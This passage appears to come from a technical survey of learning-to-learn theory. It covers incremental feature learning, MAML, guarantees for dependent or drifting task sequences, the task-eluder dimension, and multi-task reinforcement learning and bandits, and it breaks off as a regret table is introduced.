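Features are harder to learn by small steps, because averaging two equally good ones can give a useless result. For example, b·x and −b·x average to zero. *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* avoids this by learning a d × d matrix M instead of the features themselves. For a single feature b·x, M is proportional to $bb^\top$, which is the same for b and −b.

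The within-task method is ridge regression with the penalty $w^\top M^{-1}w$, so M determines which directions are cheap to use. If M is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, a weight of 1 costs 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second. The constraint that the diagonal entries of M add up to at most 1/λ prevents the learner from making every direction cheap. After fitting, the training error on a task is

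$$m\,\big\|(XMX^\top+mI)^{-1}y\big\|^2,$$

where the rows of X are the inputs and y contains the outputs. This is a convex function of M. The learner takes one gradient step on it for each task, restores the constraint, discards the data and finally outputs the average of its matrices.

For squared loss, inputs of length at most 1 and outputs between 0 and 1, the average regret of this procedure is at most $4\sqrt2/(\lambda\sqrt n)$ for any sequence of tasks. It measures training errors after fitting, relative to the best fixed M. If the tasks are i.i.d., the excess transfer risk compared with the best M is at most

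$$\frac{4\sqrt{2\pi\|C\|}}{\sqrt m}\,\frac{1+\sqrt\lambda}{\lambda}+\frac{4\sqrt2}{\lambda\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ‖C‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the expected $xx^\top$. The term in m remains because the learner judges M by training error.

The bound for a batch learner that keeps all the data and finds the best M for them has the same term in m and slightly smaller constants in the other two terms. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the terms in n fall to 0.1 after about 12,300 tasks for the incremental learner and 6,000 for the batch learner. Discarding the data therefore roughly doubles the number of tasks these upper bounds require.

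In a simulation with 50 input dimensions, the tasks' weight vectors lay in a shared 25-dimensional subspace. As the number of training tasks grew, the incremental learner's error on new tasks quickly approached the batch learner's. With 150 tasks of 50 examples each, the incremental learner took 776 seconds and the batch learner 2,003, even though the batch learner started each computation from its previous solution.

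The table leaves out constants, logarithms and confidence terms. Every guarantee for new tasks in it needs i.i.d. tasks.

| Result | Shared object | Guarantee for any task sequence | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodak and colleagues | Starting point | Yes | $\big(D^*+D/(D^*n)\big)/\sqrt m$ |
| Denevi and colleagues, biased regularisation | Centre | Not in the theorem above | $V/\sqrt m+\lVert\bar w\rVert/\sqrt n$ |
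| Denevi and colleagues, online within online | Centre | Yes | $V/\sqrt m+\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{c/n}$ |
| Denevi and colleagues, common mean | Centre | No | $Kd/n$ for fixed m |
| *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* | Feature matrix | Yes, for training error | $\sqrt{\lVert C\rVert}/(\lambda\sqrt m)+1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$ |

### When one centre is not enough

A single starting point helps little when the tasks form clusters far apart. Suppose half of the optima lie within 0.1 of a vector c of length 1, and the other half lie within 0.1 of −c. Their mean is close to zero, so the best single starting point is no better than no learning across tasks. With L = 1 and m = 100, the regret bound stays near 0.1, while a learner that knew each task's cluster would reach 0.01.

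Conditional methods address this by learning a function that chooses the centre from side information, such as a description of the task or its inputs. They can help only if that information predicts where the optimum lies. In the two-group simulation from *Learning To Learn Around A Common Mean*, inputs were centred on 0 in every coordinate for one group and on 2 for the other, so one could largely identify the group from the inputs alone. A single centre still beat separate learning because the groups' mean weight vectors, with components of 2 and 4, lay on the same side of zero.

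Shared features offer another way to handle the clusters around c and −c. The matrix $cc^\top$ suits both, because all their optima lie close to one line. A starting point can also encode this line if the model is not convex. Suppose the predictor is a(b·x), where the number a and the vector b are parameters that start at a = 0 and b = c. The gradient with respect to b is proportional to a, so the first step changes only a, and the sign of a selects the cluster. The starting point therefore supplies a feature instead of a nearby solution. The regret argument above does not cover this case, because the loss is not convex in a and b together.

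### MAML and deep networks

Deep networks are not convex either, and they are the main use of learned starting points. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) trains the starting weights φ of a network so that a few gradient steps on a new task work well. With one step of size α, it minimises

$$F(\varphi)=\mathcal L_{\text{query}}\big(\varphi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{support}}(\varphi)\big)$$

over training tasks, with the two losses measured on each task's support and query sets. By the chain rule, the gradient of F is

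$$\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2\mathcal L_{\text{support}}(\varphi)\big)\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{query}}(\varphi'),$$

where φ′ is the adapted weight vector. First-order MAML drops the second derivatives to save computation. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that this simplification comes without a guarantee of global convergence. Reptile, another widely used method, moves φ a fraction of the way towards φ′. Khodak and colleagues show that it is a special case of their algorithm, so their theorems justify it for convex losses.

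Discarding old tasks is not part of MAML itself. *Online Meta-Learning* (2019) adapts MAML to tasks that arrive in sequence. Its method, follow the meta-leader, picks the starting point that would have worked best on all tasks so far. Doing this exactly requires storing data from past tasks.

For non-convex losses, the theory mostly concerns optimisation. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) summarises proofs that MAML, with suitable step and batch sizes, reaches a point where the gradient of its objective is nearly zero. Such a point can still have a high loss, so these results do not bound the transfer risk. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that convexity rarely holds for deep networks but is a useful assumption when only the last, linear layer adapts to each task. The convex theory then applies to that layer, but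 not to learning the features beneath it.

A recent guarantee for language models also relies on convexity. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) compares a MAML starting point with ordinary joint training on all tasks, for models that learn from people's preferences between responses. If each task's loss is strongly convex with constant μ, the length of its gradient at any point is at least μ times the distance to the task's optimum. The expected squared distance from the jointly trained model to a random task's optimum is therefore at most σ²/μ², where σ² is the variance of the task gradients at that model. For small adaptation steps, MAML lowers this bound by an amount proportional to the step size. The losses of large neural networks are not strongly convex in all their weights, so the result explains why MAML might help but does not guarantee that it will.

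*Provable Meta-Learning with Low-Rank Adaptations* (2024) proves a result for a non-convex problem. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a large model by adding a matrix of low rank r to a weight matrix, which takes far fewer parameters than changing every weight. In the paper's linear model, the true matrix for each task is a common matrix plus a task-specific one of low rank. Ordinary retraining fits one matrix to all n tasks, which mixes the task-specific parts into the common one. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the fitted matrix is the average of the task matrices. The correction for a new task can then have rank as high as (n + 1)r, too high for a rank-r update.

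The proposed method jointly fits the common matrix and a separate low-rank correction for each task. Any global minimum of its training objective allows exact fine-tuning to unseen tasks. With at least three tasks and a large enough input dimension, the minimum is unique up to rotations of each correction's factors. Three tasks can be enough because the learner has to recover only the common matrix, whereas the shared-subspace learners had to see every direction in which tasks can differ. With two tasks, every point that satisfies the usual first- and second-order conditions for a minimum is a global minimum, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a worse local one. These theorems cover only the minima themselves and do not give the number of examples per task a learner needs to find them.

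## Guarantees when tasks are not independent draws

A regret bound holds for any sequence of tasks but guarantees nothing about the next task. Converting it into a bound on transfer risk requires tasks drawn independently from a fixed environment, and many task streams don't meet that condition. Tasks can arrive in batches from the same source, the environment can drift, or someone can choose the next task for reasons the learner does not know. A guarantee for later tasks then requires some other assumption about how they relate to earlier ones.

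### Tasks that depend on each other

In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2015) first keep a single environment but let the tasks drawn from it depend on each other. In their example, each task is to predict the outcome of a chess game, and games that share a player are not independent.

To measure the dependence, we draw a graph with a point for each task and a line between any two dependent tasks. We then divide the tasks into groups with no lines inside them, so the tasks in each group are independent. The fewer groups this takes, the closer the tasks are to an i.i.d. sample. Groups may also overlap if each has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights of the groups containing any given task add up to 1. The total weight of all groups is the *chromatic weight* χ. For example, if five tasks form a ring and each depends on its two neighbours, three non-overlapping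 groups, each with weight 1, give χ = 3. The five pairs of non-neighbours, each with weight ½, give χ = 2.5.

Pentina and Lampert's earlier PAC-Bayes bound for i.i.d. tasks carries over almost unchanged. The terms that shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ become

$$\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{n}}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\hat\Pi\,\|\,\Pi)+\frac18+\ln\frac{2s}{\delta}\Big),$$

where the divergence between hyper-posterior and hyper-prior is the same as before and s is the number of groups. Apart from ln s, the only change is that $\sqrt{\chi/n}$ replaces $1/\sqrt n$, so n dependent tasks count for as much as n/χ independent ones. The terms for individual tasks stay the same because the training sets are still independent once the tasks are fixed. Only the step from the environment to the tasks needs a new argument, which applies Hoeffding's lemma within each group and then averages over the groups.

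Suppose 100 randomly chosen players hold a tournament in which everyone plays everyone else once. The 4,950 games take 99 rounds of 50 games each. Games in the same round have no player in common, so each round can serve as a group. Fewer than 99 groups would not be enough, because any one player's 99 games all depend on each other and must go in different groups. So χ = 99, and the tournament counts as n/χ = 50 independent tasks. Adding players raises this number, but rematches between the same players do not. If one task is repeated 1,000 times, n/χ is 1.

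If no task depends on more than r others, χ is at most r + 1 for the best grouping. One heavily connected cluster can still make the bound much weaker. Suppose 50 of 100 games involve the same player and the other 50 are independent of all other games. Then χ = 50, and the 100 games count as only two tasks. If the learner keeps just one of that player's games, the remaining 51 tasks are all independent. The bound still holds if the learner makes this selection before seeing the data.

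The graph does not distinguish slight dependence from total dependence. For training examples within a single task, *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) derives bounds that apply when dependence fades with distance in the graph. These bounds use both how fast the dependence fades and the number of groups.

### An environment that changes in a consistent way

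In Pentina and Lampert's second setting, each new task comes from a distribution that may depend on everything before it. A representation or prior learned from old tasks can be out of date when the next task arrives. The learner instead chooses a *transfer procedure* A, a rule that finds a predictor for the current task from the training sets of the previous and current tasks.

Something still has to stay constant for past tasks to be informative. Write $\mathrm{er}_i(A)$ for the true error of A on task i. The assumption is that, for every i,

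$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{er}_i(A)\mid\text{everything up to task } i-2\big]=\mathrm{er}(A).$$

In words, the expected quality of a procedure does not depend on when the learner applies it, although the tasks themselves may move arbitrarily far from where they started.

Pairs of consecutive tasks now take the place of single tasks, and n − 1 such pairs give a bound of the same form as in the i.i.d. case. The term that measures how much the learner has concluded about the procedures shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, while the term for individual tasks shrinks only as m grows. The proof handles even-numbered and odd-numbered pairs separately because neighbouring pairs share a task.

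Pentina and Lampert illustrate this with linear classifiers in the plane, where the inputs and their labels rotate together by 30° from one task to the next. Each candidate procedure rotates the previous task's data by some angle and then trains on both data sets together. If the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, a single fixed classifier averages 50% error over a full turn of 12 tasks, which is no better than guessing. A procedure that rotates the old data by 30° gives every task twice as many usable examples. The learner can look for this angle by minimising the bound, which contains only quantities it can compute. If the rotation later changed to 60° per task, the assumption would fail and the guarantee would no longer apply.

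### When old tasks start to hurt

These procedures use only the previous task. A learner could also train on all earlier tasks, and whether that helps depends on how the environment changes and how long each task lasts. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares two extremes. A *joint* learner trains on a mixture of all tasks so far, while an *independent* learner resets its parameters at the start of each task and trains on that task alone. The paper gives both learners the same number of updates and compares their average error on the current task during training.

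The joint learner usually begins with a lower error, but it converges to a compromise between tasks. Its final error on the current task may therefore exceed the independent learner's by some amount I, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the *instability*. The head start saves a limited total amount of error, while the instability adds to the error at every step. Let $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ be the total error that each learner accumulates above its final level during a task. With I and both totals averaged over tasks, the joint learner loses its advantage when tasks last longer than

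$$N^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{ind}}-\Delta_{\text{joint}}}{I}$$

steps, the *critical task duration*. For example, if the totals are 300 and 50 and the instability is 0.05, then N\* is 5,000 steps. With zero or negative instability, the formula sets no limit on how long old tasks remain useful.

Experiments on image classification agree with this. CLEAR is a collection of photographs in ten classes whose appearance changed gradually between 2004 and 2014. At 3,000 steps per task, the joint learner averaged 68.1% accuracy on CLEAR, and the independent learner averaged 46.5%. On a sequence of five unrelated data sets, the joint learner did worse, averaging 43.0% to the independent learner's 47.0%. When Lanzillotta and colleagues lengthened the CLEAR tasks to 12,000 steps, the joint learner's advantage fell from 21.6 to about 10 percentage points. The measured instability was close to zero at that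 length, so the theory predicts that the joint learner will stay ahead.

For quadratic losses, they also work out how many past tasks a learner should train on. If the tasks' best parameters stay within a bounded region, more history is always better in the long run. If the parameters move at a constant velocity, the learner should use only the current task. If the parameters follow a random walk, it should use a window of recent tasks. In one simulated random walk, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at ten steps, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000. At every duration, a learner with the best window did at least as well as one using the full history or only the current task.

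In the long run, the critical duration for a random walk does not depend on how fast the walk moves. Faster movement makes old data more misleading, but it also takes the solution further from the independent learner's starting point, and the two effects cancel. The critical duration does depend on the learning rate η, so the usefulness of old tasks depends on the optimiser as well as the environment. If inputs and drift are equal in all directions, the formula gives 1.5/η steps, or 150 steps for a learning rate of 0.01.

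### Learning every task in any order

All these results concern average error, and a learner with a low average can still fail completely on some tasks. *Lifelong Learning with Weighted Majority Votes* (Pentina and Urner, 2016) gives the example of an autonomous robot, which may be unable to continue after failing one task. A stricter goal is an error of at most ε on *every* task, even if an opponent picks the tasks and their order.

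Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2014), in *Efficient Representations for Life-Long Learning and Autoencoding*, achieved this for linear yes-or-no classifiers whose weight vectors lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace. The labels contain no noise, and the learner may keep its learned predictors but not the data. It learns the first task from scratch and saves the weight vector as a feature. On each later task, it first looks for a good combination of the saved vectors. If none has an error below ε, it learns the task from scratch, to a higher accuracy, and saves the new vector.

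The saved vectors are estimates, and small errors in them can produce a subspace far from the true one. Suppose one true vector points along the x-axis and the other is tilted slightly from it towards the y-axis. The learner finds the first exactly, but its estimate of the second is tilted slightly towards the z-axis. The true vectors then span the xy-plane, while the estimates span the xz-plane. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, the true and estimated planes are perpendicular even though every estimate is within 0.11 radians (about 6°) of its true vector.

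The learner avoids this because it saves a vector only when the earlier ones could not solve the task. Each new vector therefore makes an angle of at least some γ, of order ε, with the span of the earlier ones. If the learner estimates all saved vectors to within a small enough angle a, the errors merely add up, and the two subspaces differ by at most 2ka/γ. Keeping this below order ε requires a to be of order ε²/k. Learning a task that accurately takes about d/a = dk/ε² examples, and it happens at most k times. Including the examples for finding combinations on all n tasks, the total number of examples is of order

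$$\frac{dk^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{kn}{\varepsilon},$$

up to logarithms, compared with dn/ε for learning each task separately.

The proof relies on inputs that are well spread in all directions, as Gaussian inputs are. Pentina and Urner removed this restriction by combining saved predictors through weighted majority votes, which are less sensitive to small errors. Their method works for any class of predictors with finite VC dimension v and any input distributions that are similar enough across tasks. It uses on the order of (kn + vk²)/ε examples, where k is now the largest number of tasks in the sequence that majority votes over earlier ones cannot solve. This k can exceed the dimension of the subspace. A vote between two predictors always matches the one with the larger weight, or its opposite, so a third direction in the same plane can still require a new predictor.

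Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, kept linear combinations but let the learner save somewhat more than k features. The learner can then learn each feature less accurately, which reduces the total to order $dk^{1.5}/\varepsilon+kn/\varepsilon$. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, with all constants set to 1, this total falls below that of separate learning after about 32 tasks. The bound of Balcan and colleagues does so after about 10,100.

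Cao and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for learners that use a single-task method as a black box, where the method may return any vector within ε of the true one. The bound doesn't cover learners that fit several tasks jointly. They extend their own method to nonlinear features by assuming that the disagreement between two predictors grows in proportion to the angle between them. This assumption may not hold for neural networks.

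### Test first, relearn if the test fails

Noisy labels make it harder to judge whether the saved features are good enough. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, by Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, allows noise and general classes of representations and heads. Its learner fits a representation to a large sample from the first task and stores the sample. On each later task, it does the following.

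1. Draw a small sample and fit a head to it, leaving the representation unchanged.
2. Compare the head's training error with κ, the lowest error that any predictor could have on this task. If it is at most κ + ¾ε, use this head and go on to the next task.
3. Otherwise, draw a large sample of the task and store it. Then fit one representation and separate heads to all stored tasks together, and use the new predictor.

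The small sample is large enough to estimate the error of every head to within ε/4, so a head that passes the test has a true error of at most κ + ε. If the test fails, every head on the current representation has a true error above κ + ε/2, so the features are inadequate for this task.

The size of the large samples depends on how many tests will fail. The learner does not know this number beforehand, so it starts with a guess of one. Whenever the guess proves too low, the learner doubles it, clears its memory and continues with larger samples.

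### The task-eluder dimension

An opponent could try to make as many tests as possible fail by revealing the representation a little at a time. The *task-eluder dimension* limits how many tests can fail this way. It is named after the eluder dimension in sequential decision-making, which researchers explain with the example of a politician who answers many questions without revealing a position.

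For a candidate representation f′, let $e_t(f')$ be its excess error on task t, which is its error with the best head minus the lowest possible error. Task t is *ε-independent* of the earlier tasks if some f′ satisfies

$$\sum_{i<t}e_i(f')\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_t(f')>\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

So f′ looks good on all the earlier tasks but fails on the new one, which therefore provides new information. The task-eluder dimension Ξ is the length of the longest sequence of tasks, all with the same true representation, in which every task is ε-independent of the tasks before it.

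With linear features, d = 3 and k = 2, the true representation is a plane. Suppose a candidate plane's excess error on a task is the squared length of the part of the task's weight vector that lies outside the plane. Many planes contain the first task's weight vector, so a second task in a different direction can reveal new information. If a learner could fit every task exactly, two tasks in different directions would determine the plane, and Ξ would be k = 2.

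But with a tolerance of ε = 0.01, two tasks may not be enough. Suppose their weight vectors have length 1 and are 5° apart. A plane that contains the first vector but is perpendicular to the true plane has an excess error of 0 on the first task and 0.0076 on the second, so it still passes. It fails completely on a third task at right angles to the first, so a two-dimensional subspace can contain three independent tasks.

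For linear features, Wang and colleagues prove that Ξ is at most of order k ln(1/ε). The proof starts with the k × k matrix εI and adds $\alpha_t\alpha_t^\top$ for the head $\alpha_t$ of each task in the sequence. Each independent task multiplies the determinant by at least a constant factor greater than 1. The determinant starts at $\varepsilon^k$, and with heads of length at most 1 it cannot exceed $(\varepsilon+t/k)^k$ after t tasks, so it can be multiplied this way only about k ln(1/ε) times.

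After each joint fit, the learner's representation has a total excess error of at most ε on the stored tasks. If it then fails the test on a new task, the representation serves as f′ in the definition, so the new task is ε-independent of the stored ones. With guess doubling, the learner performs at most 2Ξ joint fits, even for an endless sequence of tasks.

The definition requires an excess error of at most ε on all earlier tasks together. Wang and colleagues show that requiring this on each earlier task separately fails even for linear classifiers. A candidate with an error between ε/2 and ε on some task would be acceptable on every past occurrence of the task but inadequate on the next, so the same task could count as new information forever.

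### How many examples this takes

Limiting the total error makes the joint fits expensive. With Ξ stored tasks, the average excess error per task must be at most ε/Ξ. By Baxter's theorem for fixed tasks, that takes on the order of

$$\frac{\Xi}{\varepsilon^2}\big(\ln\mathcal C_{\mathcal F}+\Xi\ln\mathcal C_{\mathcal G}\big)$$

examples of each, where $\mathcal C_{\mathcal F}$ and $\mathcal C_{\mathcal G}$ are the capacities of the representations and the heads. Adding up the stored samples and the small test samples gives a total of order

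$$\frac{n\ln\mathcal C_{\mathcal G}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\Xi^2}{\varepsilon^2}\big(\ln\mathcal C_{\mathcal F}+\Xi\ln\mathcal C_{\mathcal G}\big),$$

up to logarithms. With this many examples, the excess error is at most ε on all n tasks at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The second term is the price of learning the representation, and apart from logarithms it does not grow with n. For linear features, the logarithms of the capacities are of order dk and k, and Ξ is of order k. The total is then of order

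$$\frac{kn+dk^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Learning n linear tasks separately takes on the order of dn/ε² examples. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lifelong learner needs fewer examples after about 1,010 tasks. With 10,000 tasks it needs about a ninth as many, and the ratio approaches k/d, or one hundredth, as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues did not try to find the sharpest bound for this case. The factor k³ comes from a general method that also covers deep networks with finite task-eluder dimension.

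They measured the number of updates on simulated yes-or-no tasks with d = 10 and a target excess error of 0.05. Each run had 50 tasks. The table shows how many times the learner fitted a representation, including on the first task, averaged over ten runs.

| Shared features, k | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

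The counts are close to k, except for eight features with high noise, where the learner apparently reached the target on these 50 tasks without the whole subspace. The stored samples were smaller than the theorem requires by roughly a factor of k.

In two further experiments, each of the 50 tasks was to distinguish one class of images from five others. On handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units needed 4.9 updates on average to keep errors below 5%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network with over 11 million parameters needed 8.0 updates to keep errors below 15%. No bound on the task-eluder dimension is known for these networks, but the counts are evidence that the method can work beyond the linear case. The tasks in all three experiments were chosen at random, and an opponent who chose the order might force more updates.

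### The price of a guarantee for every task

The theorem for arbitrary order makes two strong assumptions. One representation must allow an optimal predictor for every task, and all tasks must have the same input distribution, though Wang and colleagues expect that they could relax the second assumption. If no such representation exists, a head that passes the test is still good, because the test does not depend on how the task arose. But heads may keep failing the test, and a joint fit may not find a good predictor for the current task.

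The learner must also know the noise level κ of each task. If the best head on the current features has a high error, the labels may be too noisy for any predictor to do better, or they may depend on a feature that the learner lacks. Wang and colleagues construct two versions of a linear problem in which the known features explain nothing. The outputs are pure noise in one version, while in the other a direction outside the known features determines 99% of their variance. No test can reliably distinguish the two with fewer than order √d examples. So if the learner doesn't know the noise level, no test whose sample size depends only on the heads can work in general.

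The learner can use an upper limit on the noise instead of the exact levels, but the guarantee is then weaker. If it knows only that every task's lowest possible error is at most 0.2, it is guaranteed an error of at most 0.2 + ε on each task, and this bound is no tighter for tasks where almost perfect prediction is possible. The image experiments used a fixed error target of this kind.

Finally, the learner must store old examples. The number stored stays bounded as tasks are added, but the bound is of order dk³/ε² in the linear case, or 100 million examples when d = 1,000, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and the constants are 1. In the same setting, the learner of Balcan and colleagues stores at most ten feature vectors of 1,000 numbers each, plus a head for each task, but it needs noiseless labels.

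A learner can do without a shared representation. In *Accumulating Knowledge for Lifelong Online Learning*, Shui, Hedhli and Gagné (2018) combine a weighted vote of all earlier classifiers with a new classifier trained from scratch on each task. The new classifier gains influence as examples come in. Their bound on the number of mistakes holds for each task without any assumption about how the tasks arise, and it grows only slowly with the number of earlier classifiers. But it guarantees an advantage over learning from scratch only if one of those classifiers suits the new task.

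### What takes the place of independent draws

The table lists the main assumption behind each result and the kind of error it controls.

| Approach | In place of i.i.d. tasks | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentina and Lampert, dependent tasks | A fixed environment and a known pattern of dependence | Average error on new tasks |
| Pentina and Lampert, drift | Transfer procedures whose expected quality stays constant | Expected error on the next task |
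| Lanzillotta and colleagues | A known type of drift, such as a random walk | Average error during training |
| Balcan and colleagues; Cao and colleagues | One subspace for all tasks, well-spread inputs and labels without noise | Error on every task |
| Pentina and Urner | Few tasks that earlier predictors cannot solve by vote, similar inputs and labels without noise | Error on every task |
| Wang and colleagues | One correct representation, the same inputs for all tasks and known noise levels | Error on every task |
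| Shui and colleagues | No assumption, but a gain only if an earlier classifier fits | Number of mistakes on each task |

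## Agents that act: bandit and reinforcement-learning tasks

In every task so far, the learner could not influence the distribution its examples came from. In a decision problem, the learner sees only the result of the action it chooses, so its choices determine its data. A shop that recommends one product learns nothing about how the customer would have liked another. Trying uncertain actions, called exploration, gives up reward now for information that may raise reward later. A sequence of tasks adds a second reason to explore, because information that isn't worth the lost reward in the current task may raise reward in many later ones.

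Theorists mostly use two models. In a *bandit* task, the learner faces the same choice for m rounds, and each action brings a noisy reward with a fixed mean. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the learner takes one of A actions in one of S states, and the state and action together determine the distributions of the reward and the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Regret now means the reward that the best policy for the task would have earned, minus the learner's reward, and m counts rounds, steps or episodes of a task instead of examples.

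### Recognising a task from a finite set of types

Tasks are related in a simple way when they come from a few recurring types. Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tutoring system with a few types of student, such as honours, standard and remedial. In their model, each task is drawn independently from C types of MDP, which have the same states and actions but different rewards or transitions. The learner knows an upper bound on C, but not the types, their probabilities or the type of the current task.

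In the first phase, the learner explores each task separately with a standard single-task algorithm. It then groups the tasks whose estimated rewards and transitions are similar and pools the data within each group. This phase must be long enough for every type to appear. If a type has probability at least p, then $n_1$ independent tasks all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^{n_1}\le e^{-pn_1}$. Adding this up over C types gives at most $Ce^{-pn_1}$, which is no more than δ if

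$$n_1\ge\frac1p\ln\frac C\delta.$$

For C = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 106 tasks, however complicated the MDPs are. The number cannot be much lower, since seeing a given type that has probability 0.05 at least once, with 95% confidence, takes 59 tasks.

Very rare types would make $n_1$ huge, so Brunskill and Li assume a known minimum type probability p. A learner that only needs good average results doesn't need this assumption. The chance that a type with probability $p_i$ is absent from the first n tasks and then appears in the next one is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$, which is at most $1/(en)$ for any $p_i$. Summed over C types, the chance that the next task is of an unseen type is at most $C/(en)$, which is below 5% after 74 tasks when C = 10.

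The learner needs some minimum difference between types to group tasks correctly. Brunskill and Li assume that any two types differ by more than Γ in the rewards or transitions of at least one state–action pair. If the learner estimates every pair to within Γ/4, two tasks are of the same type exactly when their estimates differ by at most Γ/2 at every pair.

In the second phase, the learner starts each task with the C learned models as candidates. It visits state–action pairs on which two candidates disagree and eliminates the one that predicts worse. When only one candidate remains, the learner combines the stored data for that task type with the data from the current task, and usually needs no further exploration.

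Brunskill and Li measure sample complexity by the number of steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. Let q be the number of observations needed to estimate one state–action pair accurately enough for a near-optimal policy, and let D be the largest average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. Leaving out logarithms and a factor common to both cases, the sample complexity per task is

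$$qSA\ \text{ from scratch},\qquad qC+\frac{DC^2}{\Gamma^2}\ \text{ in the second phase},$$

plus a one-off cost of CqSA for completing the models. The term with Γ is the cost of recognising the type, because there are about C² pairs of candidates to tell apart.

With SA = 10,000, q = 10,000, C = 10, D = 50 and Γ = 0.1, the learner takes 100 million poor steps on a task from scratch and 600,000 in the second phase. Including the first phase and the one-off poor steps, its total falls below that of separate learning after about 117 tasks. However, the theorem also requires every task to last at least on the order of DSA/Γ² steps, or 50 million here, so the required task length still depends on the number of states even though the number of poor steps no longer does.

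Exploring for the sake of later tasks does not increase this bound. As long as Γ is larger than ε, recognising a type takes less accuracy than acting well in it, so the learner would have collected the necessary data anyway. The independent draws matter only in the first phase, because if every type appears there, later tasks can come in any order. But the learner would match a type that first appears in the second phase to a wrong model, since it eliminates candidates until one is left.

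Brunskill and Li tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with three equally likely task types. The formula gives a first phase of 13 tasks in this case. Over 150 tasks, the learner earned less reward than a Bayesian method at first but more in total.

### Continuous states

The learner cannot visit every state when states are continuous, such as positions or speeds. Liu, Guo and Brunskill (2016), in *PAC Continuous State Online Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Identification*, extend the method by assuming that the *Q-function*, the expected reward from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards, changes gradually. A covering number of the state–action space replaces SA in the sample complexity of learning from scratch. The first phase is as long as before, and the sample complexity of later tasks again depends on C instead of the size of the space.

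The learner recognises types by their Q-functions, because transition probabilities are hard to represent when states are continuous. It goes to a state–action pair where two candidate types have different Q-values, follows each candidate's best policy from there several times, and compares the rewards with the candidates' predictions. The route to that pair also depends on the unknown type, so the learner tries each candidate's route in turn.

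In a simulation, the learner had to control a mass on a spring, and each task used one of three combinations of mass, stiffness and damping. After a first phase of 15 tasks, it did better than learners that treated every task as new or all tasks as the same. It also did better than an existing method that was given 50 times as many episodes per task and the grouping of tasks by type.

### The cost of many types

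A learner with unlimited training could know all C types exactly and would only have to recognise the current one. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) study how much this knowledge reduces regret. Without further assumptions, regret over m episodes still grows like $\sqrt m$ in the worst case, as it does for a learner with no training. If every two types can be told apart at some reachable state–action pair, an existing algorithm has regret of order C² ln(Cm), which grows far more slowly with m.

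Mutti and Tamar prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to C ln m under this condition. For example, if a building has one door for each type, and opening a door reveals only whether the task is of that type, a learner that knows the building perfectly may still have to open nearly every door. More training cannot reduce this regret, which is similar to the terms in m that remained in earlier bounds however large n was.

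More structure among the types can lower the C² factor. If the types form K clusters of at most N types each, and the learner can first identify the cluster, the factor becomes K² + N². For 100 types in ten clusters of ten, that is 200 instead of 10,000. If one observation always rules out at least half of the remaining types, the factor becomes about log₂ C, or 7 for 100 types.

### Linear bandits with shared features

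Tasks need not repeat if they share features. In a *linear bandit*, an action is a vector a of d numbers, and its mean reward is a·β for an unknown weight vector β. Tasks share features when their weight vectors all lie in the same unknown k-dimensional subspace, as in the shared-subspace model for regression.

For a single task, suppose the learner spends r rounds testing d perpendicular directions equally often. It can estimate each coordinate of β with variance of about d/r, so the squared error of the whole vector is about d²/r. If the possible actions form a ball or an ellipsoid, each round of acting on the estimate loses reward in proportion to this squared error. Total regret over m rounds is therefore of order r + md²/r. Setting r = d√m minimizes this and gives regret of order d√m. A learner that knows the k-dimensional subspace needs to test only k directions, so its regret is of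 order k√m.

Here exploring for later tasks does reduce reward on the current one. If the learner tests only the k directions of its current estimated subspace, it learns nothing about the part of β outside that subspace. To correct the estimate, it must sometimes test all d directions, even when the current task alone would not justify this.

In *Non-Stationary Representation Learning in Sequential Linear Bandits* (2022), Qin and colleagues handle this by assuming a strong form of task diversity, in which every long enough run of tasks covers the whole subspace. The learner can then explore fully in a small number of tasks on a fixed schedule. One implementation does so in tasks 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, or 88 of the first 4,000.

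Duong drops the diversity assumption, so the tasks may use a new direction at any time. The learner therefore decides at random, before each task, whether to explore, so an opponent who chooses the tasks cannot predict which ones it will explore. With probability p, it tests all d directions and uses the result to update exponential weights over a list of candidate subspaces. Otherwise, it draws a subspace from these weights and tests only the k directions in it.

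The table gives the total regret over n tasks of m rounds each, leaving out logarithms. The last column is for d = 100, k = 10 and a million rounds per task, with all constants set to 1.

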